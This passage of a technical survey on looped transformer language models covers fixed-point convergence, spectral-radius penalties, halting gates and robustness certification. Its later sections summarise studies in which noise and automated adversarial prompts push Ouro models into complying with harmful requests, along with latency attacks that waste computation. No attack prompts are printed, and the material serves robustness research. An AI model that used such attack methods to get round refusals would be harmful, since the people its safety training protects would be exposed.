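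Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on the Simplex*, define the state so that it always stays in a bounded set. In their Geometric Fixed-Point Reasoning model (GFPR), each empty Sudoku cell holds a probability for each of the nine digits, along with some auxiliary entries. The block computes new probabilities with a softmax, and the state moves a fraction β of the way towards them. The set of all probability vectors of a given length is called a simplex, and Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that a continuous map from a product of simplices into itself has a fixed point.

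FPRM also has a fixed point, provided that training keeps the weights matched and the normalisation has a positive ε, because the calculation behind its bound shows that the loop maps a ball into itself. Daulbaev and colleagues, however, contrast the simplex with FPRM, whose architecture they say does not guarantee a fixed point. The simplex does have the advantage that every intermediate state is already a readable answer.

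A loop can have a fixed point and still not converge to it. Suppose a single cell has two possible symbols, p is the probability of the first, and the block's proposal for p is 1/(1 + exp(8p − 4)). The only fixed point is p = ½, where the proposal has slope −2. With β = 0.7, the value GFPR uses for Sudoku, each round multiplies a small deviation from ½ by 0.3 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1. The state therefore moves away from ½ and oscillates forever, although it stays between 0 and 1. If β were below 2/3, nearby states would converge to ½.

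Both failures occur in practice. On a few test puzzles, GFPR settles on a stable but wrong grid. In Buehlmaier's models with random weights, the state was still changing after 20,000 rounds for one or two initialisations out of ten, although all of them satisfied the constraint on D.

### Convergence from an assumed contraction

If the block is a contraction, Banach's theorem rules out both failures. Movahedi and colleagues apply the theorem to FPRM, whose block is a contraction if α₂λ < 1, where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers in one round. α₂ is easy to read from the trained model, but λ is hard to bound. The earlier bound for a single attention head after LayerNorm was in the millions. With such a λ, α₂ would have to be below one millionth, and each round would erase almost everything in the state. Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is not guaranteed to hold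 in practice, and they saw inputs on which the state kept oscillating.

FPRM takes damped steps to stop the oscillation. Each step moves the state a fraction η of the way towards the block's output, so the step's derivative has an eigenvalue 1 − η + ην for each eigenvalue ν of the block's derivative. If every ν at a fixed point has a real part below 1, a small enough η gives all the step's eigenvalues an absolute value below 1, and the fixed point attracts nearby states. FPRM lowers η whenever the residual stops improving.

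Daulbaev and colleagues tested the public FPRM model on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 89% of them but never stopped at a fixed point. The median residual was 3.1% of the state's size, and no residual was below 0.1%. On one puzzle they examined closely, the leading eigenvalues where the model stopped were about −0.13 ± 1.03i, with absolute value 1.04. A contraction in any fixed norm has a spectral radius below 1 at every state, so this trained model doesn't satisfy α₂λ < 1. These eigenvalues meet the weaker condition for damping, and any η below 0.966 would have made the steps shrink disturbances in this direction. But the model stopped with η at about 0.99, where each step still enlarged them by 3%. On the same puzzle, GFPR's residual fell to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

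Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, proves a contraction condition for a loop made of a single attention head, without LayerNorm or an MLP. The theorem assumes that the whole input and the whole state each have norm at most 1 and that the value matrix N has norm at most ½. In one version of the result, the head is a contraction if

(2‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + ‖P‖)·‖N‖ < 1,

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and P holds the attention weights. Here ‖P‖ and ‖N‖ are the square roots of the sums of squared entries. If every token attends equally to all the others, ‖P‖ is 1. If each of 1,000 tokens attends to only one, ‖P‖ is about 32, so ‖N‖ has to be below 0.032.

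Lam trained a model with eight numbers per token to find an earlier copy of the current token and return the token that followed it, a task that requires focused attention. The model was trained on sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and could then handle sequences of 1,000.

More seriously, the theorem and the trained model use different updates. The theorem is about Z⁺ = F(X + Z), where F is the attention head, X the input and Z the state, but Lam's trained model computes Z⁺ = Z + F(X + Z). If F multiplies a disturbance by 0.5, the theorem's loop halves it each round, but the trained loop makes it 1.5 times as large. Even if the trained weights satisfied the inequality, that wouldn't prove the model converges.

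### Penalising the spectral radius

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the training objective without changing the architecture. The method, STARS, is meant to bring the spectral radius of the block's derivative J at the fixed point below 1. Finding the fixed point during training would take too much computation, so STARS evaluates J at the state after a randomly chosen number of rounds. It then multiplies a random vector by J, rescales the result to a vector v of length 1, and uses ‖Jv‖ as an estimate of the spectral radius. The training objective is 0.9 times the usual loss plus 0.1 times ‖Jv‖².

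One multiplication is too few for a reliable estimate. Suppose that J doubles one direction and halves everything perpendicular to it, in a space of a million dimensions. A random vector has such a small component in the unstable direction that the estimate is about 0.5, although the spectral radius is 2. The estimate can also be too high. The matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9) has spectral radius 0.9, but starting from (0, 1) gives 1.8. Yang and colleagues accept that single estimates are noisy and argue that the correction points in the right direction across batches. Averaging wouldn't help in the million-dimensional example, because almost every random vector gives the same wrong value.

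STARS still improves results. A small model trained with it on four-digit addition answered correctly at every number of rounds, and its state settled at a fixed point. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
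| Fine-tuned | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuned with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS halves the drop between four and eight rounds. But even this model doesn't converge in the four rounds it normally runs, because further rounds would change nothing if its state had reached a fixed point. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, add that STARS alters what the model had learned and reduces accuracy on unfamiliar or difficult tasks.

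The penalty also can't be strong enough to make a carry loop such as Ouro's a contraction, because the loop would then converge to the same fixed point whatever the prompt. Ouro needs many separate stable fixed points, which a small spectral radius at each one would allow.

Yang and colleagues adopted the penalty after comparing twelve block designs on the addition task. With pre-norm, the model stayed accurate for some rounds beyond the number used in training, but the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. With post-norm, the state stayed bounded but settled on wrong answers. Penalising the distance between successive states hardly helped. They describe this tension between stability and performance as irreconcilable in current designs. Their own addition model, a post-norm design trained with STARS, avoids this tension. FPRM, which uses scaled pre-norm, at least keeps the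 state bounded while solving 94.2% of a collection of hard Sudokus, but neither result is about language.

Liu and colleagues control the updates directly. They freeze the model, train small added modules that rescale and correct each update, and cap the update's length. When LoopVL, a looped model for images and text, ran at twice its usual depth, its accuracy on questions about charts fell from 76.3% to 14.7%. With the added modules, its accuracy at that depth was 72.6%. The cap prevents very large updates but doesn't force the updates to shrink, so this method provides no proof of convergence either.

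### Observing that the updates shrink

For the larger language models, the evidence for convergence is empirical. Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 rounds on 256 school mathematics problems. After every layer, they measured how far the state was from its value at the same layer in the last round. This distance is zero in round 128 by construction, so the useful measure is how early it levels off. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model, but Ouro-1.4B drifted throughout.

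In the models that settle, each layer of the loop has its own fixed point. Suppose a round consists of layers 1, 2 and 3 and leaves z unchanged. Layer 1 turns z into another state, z′. Applying layers 2, 3 and then 1 to z′ gives z′ again, so z′ is a fixed point of the same cycle started one layer later. The state therefore follows a closed path in every round, and it can look unsettled if you compare neighbouring layers.

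The derivative of the cycle has the same eigenvalues whichever layer the cycle starts from, because the matrix products XY and YX have the same eigenvalues. All the layers therefore approach their fixed points at the same rate. The operator norms can differ, however, so a disturbance may grow more if it enters at one layer than at another.

Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test, which counts a token's state as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as long as its first ones. By this test, 98–100% of tokens settled in the re-read loops, compared with 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B and 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. But a state can pass this test without converging. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit.

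Measuring only the direction of the state can also mislead. Blayney and colleagues found that some randomly initialised pre-norm loops appeared to settle only because the state had grown so large that further updates barely changed its direction. These loops did not re-read the input. Re-reading it made the state settle with most kinds of normalisation, though not with Ouro's. But re-reading doesn't always help trained models. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that one pre-norm design with re-reading reached no fixed points on chess problems and had 0% accuracy.

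Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, cite Blayney and colleagues' measurements as a reason to solve for the fixed point directly. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer produces an initial output and a second, typically smaller block refines it. The solver, Anderson acceleration, combines several recent states to compute the next one. It stops when the residual is small or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, so the model returns an answer whether or not the solver has converged.

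Training doesn't enforce convergence either. The exact gradient requires solving (I − Jᵀ)u = v, where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the fixed point, but Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad use v in place of u. If the norm of J is q < 1, the error can be as large as q/(1 − q) times the size of v. This bound equals the size of v at q = 0.5 and is nine times the size of v at q = 0.9.

Attractor Models nevertheless perform well. A model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion trained on twice as much text. The puzzle results are less certain, since Movahedi and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 91.4% on the hard Sudokus and obtained 71.4%. During training, the first proposal moves so close to the fixed point that removing the solver afterwards reduces accuracy only slightly. This makes the loop easy to solve, but most of the certification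 work then involves the ordinary transformer that makes the proposal.

Buehlmaier measured how fast small models with random weights converge once they are close to a fixed point. The models have 32 numbers per token, and all entries of D are equal.

| Entries of D | Mean spectral radius at the fixed point | Rounds to reduce the error tenfold | Still moving after 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
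| 0.3 | 0.841 | 13 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.896 | 21 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.947 | 42 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 87 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 191 | 2 of 10 |

The spectral radius was below 1 at every fixed point Buehlmaier measured. This was almost guaranteed, because only runs that converged could be measured, and a loop hardly ever converges to an unstable fixed point. The share of runs that never converged is a better measure of reliability. With D = 0.9, it was 17–20% at smaller widths and 29% at 256 numbers per token. The operator norm of J was above 1 at every measured fixed point, with means of 1.88 for D = 0.3 and 1.07 for D = 0.9, so a disturbance could grow in a single round even where the loop was stable.

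### Why a spectral radius below 1 is not a robustness certificate

Consider the re-read loop z⁺ = Jz + x with

J = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]].

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so a disturbance of the state eventually dies out, but it grows first, as in the earlier example with 0.5 on the diagonal. If z₂ changes by 1, z₁ changes by 10 after one round and by 38.7 after nine. The disturbance doesn't fall below its original size until round 63. Matrices like this one, whose operator norm exceeds their spectral radius, are non-normal.

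A change in the input does more damage than a change in the state, because the loop adds it again in every round. The fixed point is (I − J)⁻¹x, and

(I − J)⁻¹ = [[10, 1000], [0, 10]].

Changing x₂ by 1 therefore moves z₁ by 1,000, or by 844 if the loop stops after 32 rounds. In a one-dimensional loop with the same spectral radius, the factor would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the score is z₁ and equals 5. Someone who relied on the spectral radius would certify a radius of 0.5, but an input change of 0.005 can change the decision.

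Most transformer language models have this structure because a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes J triangular when the coordinates are grouped by token. Buehlmaier proves that its eigenvalues then depend only on the blocks that describe how each token affects itself. In the example, z₂ could belong to an early token and z₁ to a later one. Replacing the 10 with 10,000 would make the later token a thousand times as sensitive without changing the spectral radius. These effects between tokens matter most for an attack that changes one word. They were fairly small in Buehlmaier's models, where most of the temporary growth arose within tokens.

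The spectral radius at a fixed point also applies to only one input and to starting states close to that point. In the earlier example z = tanh(2z + x) with x = −0.51, the derivative at the fixed point 0.788 is 0.76, but a slightly lower x makes this fixed point disappear. Even with x unchanged, a loop that starts from −0.8 ends in the other class.

A looped transformer may not give its answer at its fixed point. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across several positions, always using eight rounds. Its accuracy was 100% after eight rounds, 89% after nine and 42% after ten. From the twelfth round on, it was no better than chance. The state settled later, at a fixed point with a spectral radius of 0.72, compared with 0.84 before training. But in the eighth round, when the model gives its answer, the spectral radius was 1.24 for one test input and 1.66 for another. Certifying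 this model's fixed point would therefore not certify its answers. Training with a random number of rounds between 7 and 16 kept accuracy high across that range, but not outside it.

### From convergence to a certificate

A certificate has to cover every input in the ball and the state from which the model computes its answer. The claims about convergence fall short of this in different ways.

| What is claimed | Where | Do the trained weights satisfy it? | What a certificate still needs |
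|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded states and a fixed point | Parcae-like models, FPRM, GFPR | yes, by construction | proof that the loop ends in a region where one label wins |
| Convergence if the block contracts | FPRM, Lam's attention loop | no for FPRM; Lam's theorem covers a different update | a proved contraction factor and a bound on sensitivity to the input |
| Smaller spectral radius through a penalty | STARS | the penalty sets no limit | an upper bound on the norm of J for all relevant states and inputs |
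| Shrinking updates | Huginn, Parcae, Attractor Models | on the inputs tested | bounds for whole sets of states instead of single runs |

The first of these does not strictly require convergence. Suppose a verifier finds a set of states that all give the same label, and shows that the block maps this set into itself for every input in the ball. Once the state enters the set, the label can no longer change, even if the state oscillates forever. The verifier then only has to show that every input in the ball brings the state into the set before the model answers. GFPR is a natural candidate for this approach because the states in which a given digit leads in every cell form a convex set.

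A contraction proof can depend on the choice of norm. The matrix J in the example stretches ordinary length about tenfold, but it becomes a contraction with factor 0.951 if z₂ counts 100 times as much as z₁. A change of 1 in x₂ has size 100 in this norm, so the fixed point moves by at most 100/(1 − 0.951), or about 2,000. The true value is 1,000, so the bound is valid and only about twice as large as necessary.

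Such a norm exists for every matrix with a spectral radius below 1, but it is hard to find a single norm that works for every state and input the certificate has to cover. Buehlmaier concludes that certifying even the small models would require a norm adapted to each model, because simpler bounds exceeded 1 at every fixed point tested.

A penalty such as STARS could make this search easier, but its estimate can't replace the bound because power iteration can miss the direction in which J stretches most. Yang and colleagues penalised the spectral radius because they considered a limit on the norm too restrictive for the model, but the norm is the more useful target for certification.

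Measurements of shrinking updates can at least help a verifier choose which states to test. The verifier could define a small set around the state where a trained model settles and apply Craft's containment test to it. Even if the set passes, the fixed point may not be unique, so the verifier also has to show that the loop enters the set from its actual starting state, which Huginn and Parcae choose at random.

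## Starting state, prompt and stopping time

Researchers who call a loop stable can mean that its result hardly depends on its starting state, on small changes to the prompt, or on the number of rounds it runs. A robustness certificate covers small changes to the prompt, but most of the evidence on looped language models concerns the starting state or the number of rounds.

A contraction is stable in all three senses, though not equally. In the earlier re-read loop z⁺ = qz + Bx, with q below 1, only a share qᵏ of a difference between two starting states remains after k rounds. The effect of a prompt change instead grows towards B/(1 − q) times its size, and all rounds after the kth together move the state by at most qᵏ/(1 − q) times the length of the first step. For B = 1 and k = 100:

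| q | Share of a starting difference left | Effect of a prompt change, endless loop | Movement still to come, relative to the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 2 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 100 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 905 |

At q = 0.9, the starting state has almost no effect after a hundred rounds, yet the loop amplifies a prompt change tenfold. Testing the starting state also gives no information about B. With q = 0.5 and B = 1,000, the effect of the starting state fades as quickly as in the first row, but a change of 0.001 in the prompt moves the result by 2.

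### Noise in the starting state

In October 2026, Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting states of eight looped language models. Five were carry loops: Ouro in two sizes, a reasoning-tuned version of each, and LoopUS. The other three were the re-read loops Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, a looped version of OLMo-2. The prompts included harmful requests, trivia and exam questions. For each prompt, they generated one answer without noise and three at each noise level. The noise ranged from 0.25 to 12 times the starting state's norm for Ouro, and from 4 to 50 times for the re-read loops.

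Even with noise at 50 times the norm, the re-read models gave broken, on-topic and refusing answers about as often as they did without noise. Every carry model collapsed at four times the norm. Between 46% and 89% of their answers were broken text, and most of the rest were fluent but unrelated to the prompt.

The noise did not affect these overall rates for the re-read models, but it did change their answers. At the highest noise level, the word overlap between noisy and clean answers was 0.77 for Rec-OLMo, 0.63 for Huginn and 0.39 for Parcae. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a loop whose result did not depend on its starting state would have produced the same text again. The noise therefore clearly changed some token choices, though the overlap exaggerates how many, because one changed token can redirect the rest of an answer.

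Noise reduced Ouro-1.4B's refusals before it damaged the model's fluency. The model refused 73% of safety prompts without noise and 25% with noise at twice the norm. Ouro-2.6B's refusal rate fell much less, from 66% to 57%, and both reasoning-tuned versions refused more often with noise than without it. Olszowiec and colleagues read the 73 answers in which Ouro-1.4B no longer refused but stayed on topic. Only 12 followed the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began to reason but never reached an answer. Across the four Ouro models, noise at this level turned refusals into harmful answers in 25 of 1,000 cases. The re-read models refused at most 7% of the safety prompts without noise, which is too few to test whether refusals survive it.

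The contrast between the two kinds of loop is largely due to where the noise enters. A re-read loop starts from a random state and receives the prompt in every round, so noise in the starting state leaves the prompt intact. In Ouro, the starting state is the embedded prompt, so noise at four times its norm overwhelms the prompt before the first round, and no later round can recover it. This study did not add noise to the encoded prompt that a re-read loop receives in every round, which a fair comparison would do.

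The paper is also inconsistent about which positions received noise. Its main text mentions only the last token of the prompt, while its appendix includes every prompt token. The appendix's definition fits the results better, since noise on the last token alone would leave the earlier tokens available to the model.

Tests with random noise provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, even on a carry loop. Ouro's state has 2,048 entries per token, so random noise with the same norm as the state typically has a component of only 1/√2048, or about 2%, of that norm along any one direction. An attacker could put the entire change into the direction to which the model is most sensitive. In a re-read loop, someone who only writes the prompt can't change the starting state but controls the input that the loop reads in every round.

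The study's measurements inside the loop don't give a value for q either. They compare noisy and clean states token by token through two generated answers, which soon contain different words, so the states would differ even if the loop had forgotten the noise. In Huginn, the difference after 16 rounds was still 93–97% of its first-round size, which would make q about 0.997 if it measured forgetting.

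### What a carry loop loses by settling

If a carry loop is a contraction, all prompts of the same length end in the same state. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Asher Labovich asks what happens when such a loop has several fixed points. His theorem has two premises:

- The block f is smooth and depends only on the state z and the weights.
- At every fixed point, small changes to the state and the weights together can move f(z) − z in any direction.

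Under these premises, for almost every choice of weights, I − J is invertible at every fixed point, where J is the derivative of the block f with respect to the state z. Then f(z) − z is nonzero at all other states close to a fixed point, so each fixed point is isolated. There are therefore at most countably many fixed points, and only finitely many if normalisation keeps the states bounded. The weights alone determine these points, so the prompt can only affect which one the iteration reaches.

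Labovich also shows that small changes to the prompt stop mattering if the loop converges to a fixed point where J has spectral radius below 1. The derivative of the state with respect to the prompt then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, the loop z⁺ = tanh(2z) has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.958, and the one it settles at depends only on the sign of the starting value. It converges to 0.958 from both 0.01 and 0.9, and to −0.958 from −0.01.

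The derivative is zero on both sides of 0, yet the result jumps by 1.9 when the starting value crosses 0. A certificate would need the distance from the prompt to this boundary, which can't be determined from the derivative. For a starting value of 0.01, that distance is only 0.01.

The theorem limits carry loops to a countable set of final states, but that set can be very large. A hundred independent copies of the tanh loop have 2¹⁰⁰ stable fixed points, enough to record the sign of every entry in a list of 100 numbers. A language model only has to choose from a finite vocabulary, so a discrete set of final states doesn't rule out correct answers. However, the settled state can't vary smoothly with the prompt.

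In Labovich's experiments, carry loops had some success on sudoku and chess problems but scored 0% on prefix sums, where training used 32-bit strings and testing used 512-bit strings. The set of fixed points depends on input length, so a selection learned at one length may not transfer to another.

The second premise remains unproved for transformers. Labovich verifies it for a linear block when the token vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many entries per vector as tokens. His prefix-sum test does not meet this condition, since it uses 512 tokens with 256 entries each. The theorem also applies only in the limit of many rounds. Ouro-1.4B normally produces its output after four rounds, when most of its states have not settled, so the output can still vary smoothly with the prompt.

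For a re-read loop that converges to a fixed point where J has spectral radius below 1, Labovich proves that the sensitivity to the prompt approaches

(I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x.

If J has norm at most q and ∂f/∂x has norm at most B, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the prompt has norm at most B/(1 − q), and it need not be zero. Like the spectral radius, this derivative is local, so it doesn't show how large a change in the prompt would lead to another fixed point.

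### When the input decides how long the loop runs

A fixed-point certificate does not cover a model that stops early. If the number of rounds is fixed, the output is still a continuous function of the input, so a certifier can allow for the remaining error, as it would for a solver's tolerance, or verify those rounds directly. But if a halting rule chooses the number of rounds for each input, a small change in the input can make the output jump.

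*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes the stopping rule used by models such as Ouro. After each round, a small learned gate outputs a probability of stopping at that point, and the model halts once the cumulative probability of having stopped reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the gate outputs 0.3 in each of the first two rounds, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the model stops after round two. If a tiny change in the input lowers the second output to 0.28, the cumulative probability is only 0.496, and the model runs a third round.

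Even when the update is a strong contraction, a small change in the input can change the number of rounds and therefore the decision. Suppose the update is z⁺ = 0.5z + x, starting from 0, and the decision is the sign of the score y = z − 1.6. The state z is 1.5x after two rounds and 1.75x after three, and the fixed point is 2x. The model stops after the first round in which the state moves by at most 0.5. The second step has length 0.5x, so the model stops after two rounds at x = 1 but after three at x = 1.001, and the score changes from −0.1 to about 0.15.

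| Stopping rule | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 1.001 | Safe radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two rounds | −0.100 | −0.099 | 0.067 |
| Always three rounds | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.086 |
| Exact fixed point | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.200 |
| Stop when the step is at most 0.5 | −0.100 | 0.152 | 0 |

Each of the first three models is robust at x = 1. The model with the halting rule has no safe radius there and no finite Lipschitz constant, since an arbitrarily small change can move the score by 0.25.

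A smaller threshold τ on the step length can make the jump harmless. If the loop is a contraction, the earlier error bound shows that the model's final score is within e = ‖G‖qτ/(1 − q) of the exact score, whichever round it stops in. The decision is therefore safe within a radius of (|exact score| − e)/L, if this is positive. In the example, τ = 0.5 gives e = 0.5, which exceeds the exact score of 0.4, so the formula certifies nothing. With τ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.15. If the loop is not a contraction, the verifier has to bound the halting signal over the whole ball, find every round in which the model could stop, and prove that the model outputs the same label in all of them.

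Removing the jump itself requires averaging the outputs of several rounds, with weights that change continuously and give each new round a weight of zero when it is first used. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaH2, a model that averages its predictions but doesn't meet this condition. After each round, TaH2 estimates the probability g that continuing is worthwhile, and it runs another round if g is at least 0.5. When the first round leads to a second and final one, the second prediction gets the weight g. This weight is already 0.5 at the threshold, so averaging only halves the jump. A weight of 2g − 1 would remove the jump from the averaged prediction, but the extra round could still affect later tokens, which can attend to its states.

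### Gates that fire late and loops that run too long

In trained models, gates tend to stop the model long after the answer is fixed, which makes harmful jumps less likely. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the round after which the most likely next token no longer changed. On average, Ouro's gates fired 3.2 to 4.1 rounds later, and LoopUS's fired 16.6 rounds later. If the most likely token is the same in all the intervening rounds, it doesn't matter in which of them the model stops.

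However, noise shifted the two models' gates in opposite directions. From the third round on, 22–44% fewer tokens in Ouro-2.6B had a stopping probability above one half, while in LoopUS 25–54% more did. The researchers ran Ouro for six rounds regardless of its gate, so they did not measure how this shift would affect its answers.

Stopping late also wastes much of the computation that a gate should save. Popescu and colleagues compared learned gates with simple rules, such as stopping once the model is confident enough in its top token, on synthetic arithmetic and on both sizes of Ouro. The simple rules often did as well or better. They mainly blame joint training, in which the gate also determines how much each round counts towards the training loss, so learning when to stop changes the states from which the gate has to choose. Confidence rules don't solve the certification problem either.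 If a small change in the input lowers the confidence to just below the threshold, the model runs another round, which may favour a different token.

Running every input for the maximum number of rounds would avoid these jumps, but it can make answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. You et al. trained an Ouro-style model with two rounds and a Huginn-style model with three, both from the same ordinary language model. The last round gave a worse prediction than the first for 21.7% of tokens in the Ouro-style model and 15.9% in the Huginn-style model. TaH2, which uses adaptive stopping with at most two rounds, scored an average of 40.6% on ten benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for a version that always ran both rounds. TaH2 used 1.21 times the computation per token of a model without a loop, while the version that always ran both rounds used 1.99 times as much.

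Running more rounds than were used in training can do much more damage. Liu and colleagues report that an Ouro model fine-tuned in the usual way lost 77.2% of its score on school mathematics problems. At twice its usual depth, LoopVL's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 6.3% on questions about diagrams, but only from 91.7% to 86.6% on a test of whether objects appear in a picture. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well models predict the next word of the prompt after each round. Ouro's base models did best after three or four rounds, and the reasoning-tuned versions often did best after one or two. Huginn improved for eight to ten rounds and then stayed level.

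Re-reading the input does not always prevent overthinking. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) studied TRM, a seven-million-parameter puzzle solver that receives the puzzle again in every round. Its accuracy on hard Sudokus peaked at 62.2% and fell to 58.1% when it ran four times as long. After TRM first solved a puzzle, its step size fell to 3% of the state's size within five updates, then rose back to 10%. Within 36 updates, it had lost 19.7% of its solutions. A rule that stops the model when the step size falls to 5% would have stopped it during this dip, even though the state had not settled.

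Their own model, InfiLoop, moves the state only part of the way towards the block's output and learns how far to move it. Every puzzle it solved stayed solved for the 36 updates they checked. But its steps can shrink just because the learned step size shrinks, so certifying it would require checking the residual, as with a damped solver.

### Attacks on the prompt and on computing time

Prompts designed to attack a model do far more damage than random noise. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used three automated methods to find prompts that make Ouro comply with harmful requests. They built separate attacks for the model when it stops after one, two, three or four rounds, and tested each attack at all four stopping points.

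| Share of harmful requests answered | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29% | 30% |
| Attack, average over all combinations of depths | 50% | 66% |
| Best of the attacks built for the four depths | 74–90% | 81–98% |

More rounds made harmful answers to unaltered requests less common, but could make harmful answers more common under attack. Attacks also transferred between depths. After one standard form of safety training, attack prompts built for two rounds worked better on Ouro-2.6B at three rounds (66.2%) than prompts built for three (63.2%). A safety test at one depth therefore doesn't cover a model whose gate can choose another depth.

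Wang and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate to 4.6% and 9.9% by training several depths together and giving each its own small adjustments. An attacker who can try the prompts built for all four depths still succeeds on about a quarter of requests to the larger model. These results cover only known attacks, so they don't certify robustness. They also cover only carry loops, so they don't show whether re-reading the prompt makes such attacks easier or harder.

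Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* that equilibrium networks trained against attacks needed more solver steps to reach a fixed point, and sometimes lost their fixed-point structure.

An attacker may also want to waste computation rather than change the answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys such attacks on other models that adapt their computation to the input. Small changes to an input can eliminate all the computation an adaptive network saves. Attacks have slowed language models with early exits up to fivefold, and have made networks based on differential equations take 335% longer by forcing their solvers to use more steps. In one study of language models, training on attacked inputs failed as a defence, but cleaning the input worked comparatively well.

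There seems to be no published attack of this kind on a looped language model, but a halting gate makes one possible. With a cap of four rounds, as in Ouro, an attacker can at most force all four. The risk is greater for a model that runs until its state settles. A proved contraction factor q limits this risk, because step k is then at most qᵏ⁻¹ times as long as the first step. If the first step is never longer than 10 and the model stops once a step is no longer than 0.001, it needs at most 89 rounds for any prompt at q = 0.9, and at most 918 at q = 0.99. Without a proved q, only a cap on the number of rounds limits the computation, and an attacker may then be able to make the model answer before its state has settled.

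## Whether a provably stable loop can still solve hard problems

Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between stability and effectiveness in the looped language models they compared. Some requirements of certification do make reasoning harder, but they don't prove that a certified loop must reason badly. A certificate requires a single fixed point and a small bound on how far the output moves with the input. Reasoning requires memory for intermediate steps, a way to choose among candidate answers, and outputs that can change completely when one symbol of the problem changes.

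### Outputs that flip with one symbol

One-hot encoding, the simplest way to encode symbols, represents each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the symbol. Two different symbols differ by 1 in two entries, so they are √2 apart. Suppose a model returns its answer in the same form, and replacing one input symbol changes the answer. The input and the output both move by √2, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is enough. The correct answer scores 1 higher than any other, so the margin rule certifies a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. No model can have a larger radius at both inputs, because the two balls would then overlap, and inputs in the overlap would need two different answers.

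The same radius is possible for parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, where changing any bit flips the answer. Each string with an odd number of ones gets a score of 1, and every other string gets −1. Different strings lie at least √2 apart, so their scores differ by at most √2 times their distance. By a classical theorem, such a score can be extended to the whole space without raising this constant, which again gives a radius of 0.71 at every string. The construction works for any yes-or-no question about strings, but it is impractical as a model because its formula takes a minimum over all possible strings.

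Learned embeddings can be less favourable. If two symbols that require different answers have vectors only 0.1 apart, the certified radius can't exceed 0.05 at both. Flipping a bit changes the correct answer for parity, so no valid certificate can cover that change.

### What a contraction can store

With a contraction factor of q = 0.9, only about 12% of the difference between two states remains after 20 rounds, and less than 1/256 after 53. A contraction can therefore store little that it doesn't recompute from the input.

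Many intermediate results follow from the input, and a loop can keep those indefinitely. For example, the state could have three parts, a, b and c, where each round computes a from the input x, b from the old a, and c from the old b. After three rounds all three parts are final, and every later round reproduces them. LBENs contain many of the Lipschitz-bounded feedforward networks described earlier in this way. A loop with a unique fixed point can therefore still carry out a long chain of reasoning steps.

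The loop loses information about its own history, such as which branches a search has already ruled out. A settling loop can still carry out the search if each step has its own part of the state, as with a, b and c. But the state then grows with the length of the search, whereas an ordinary program reuses its memory.

Trained loops use their state to control what happens next. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small carry loops to follow a path through a graph. They then froze the block and trained two linear maps, each to adjust the state before one more round. The model moved one node further in 99.6% of cases with the first map and two nodes further in 98.2% with the second. A contraction would shrink the difference between the two adjusted states in this round and in every later one.

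These experiments don't show that the task requires such control. Without the added maps, the trained loops' readouts advanced at uneven speeds and then stayed at the final answer during extra rounds. So a loop can use its state as a temporary control signal and still settle.

### Problems with several answers

A proper Sudoku has one solution, which suits a network with one fixed point. But an empty 2 by 2 grid in which every row and column must contain a 1 and a 2 has two solutions, and swapping the digits turns one into the other. If the block treats the two digits alike, swapping them in any fixed point also gives a fixed point. A unique fixed point must therefore be unchanged by the swap, so it gives each digit a probability of ½ in every cell and doesn't select either solution. A loop with several stable fixed points can reach one solution or the other depending on its starting state.

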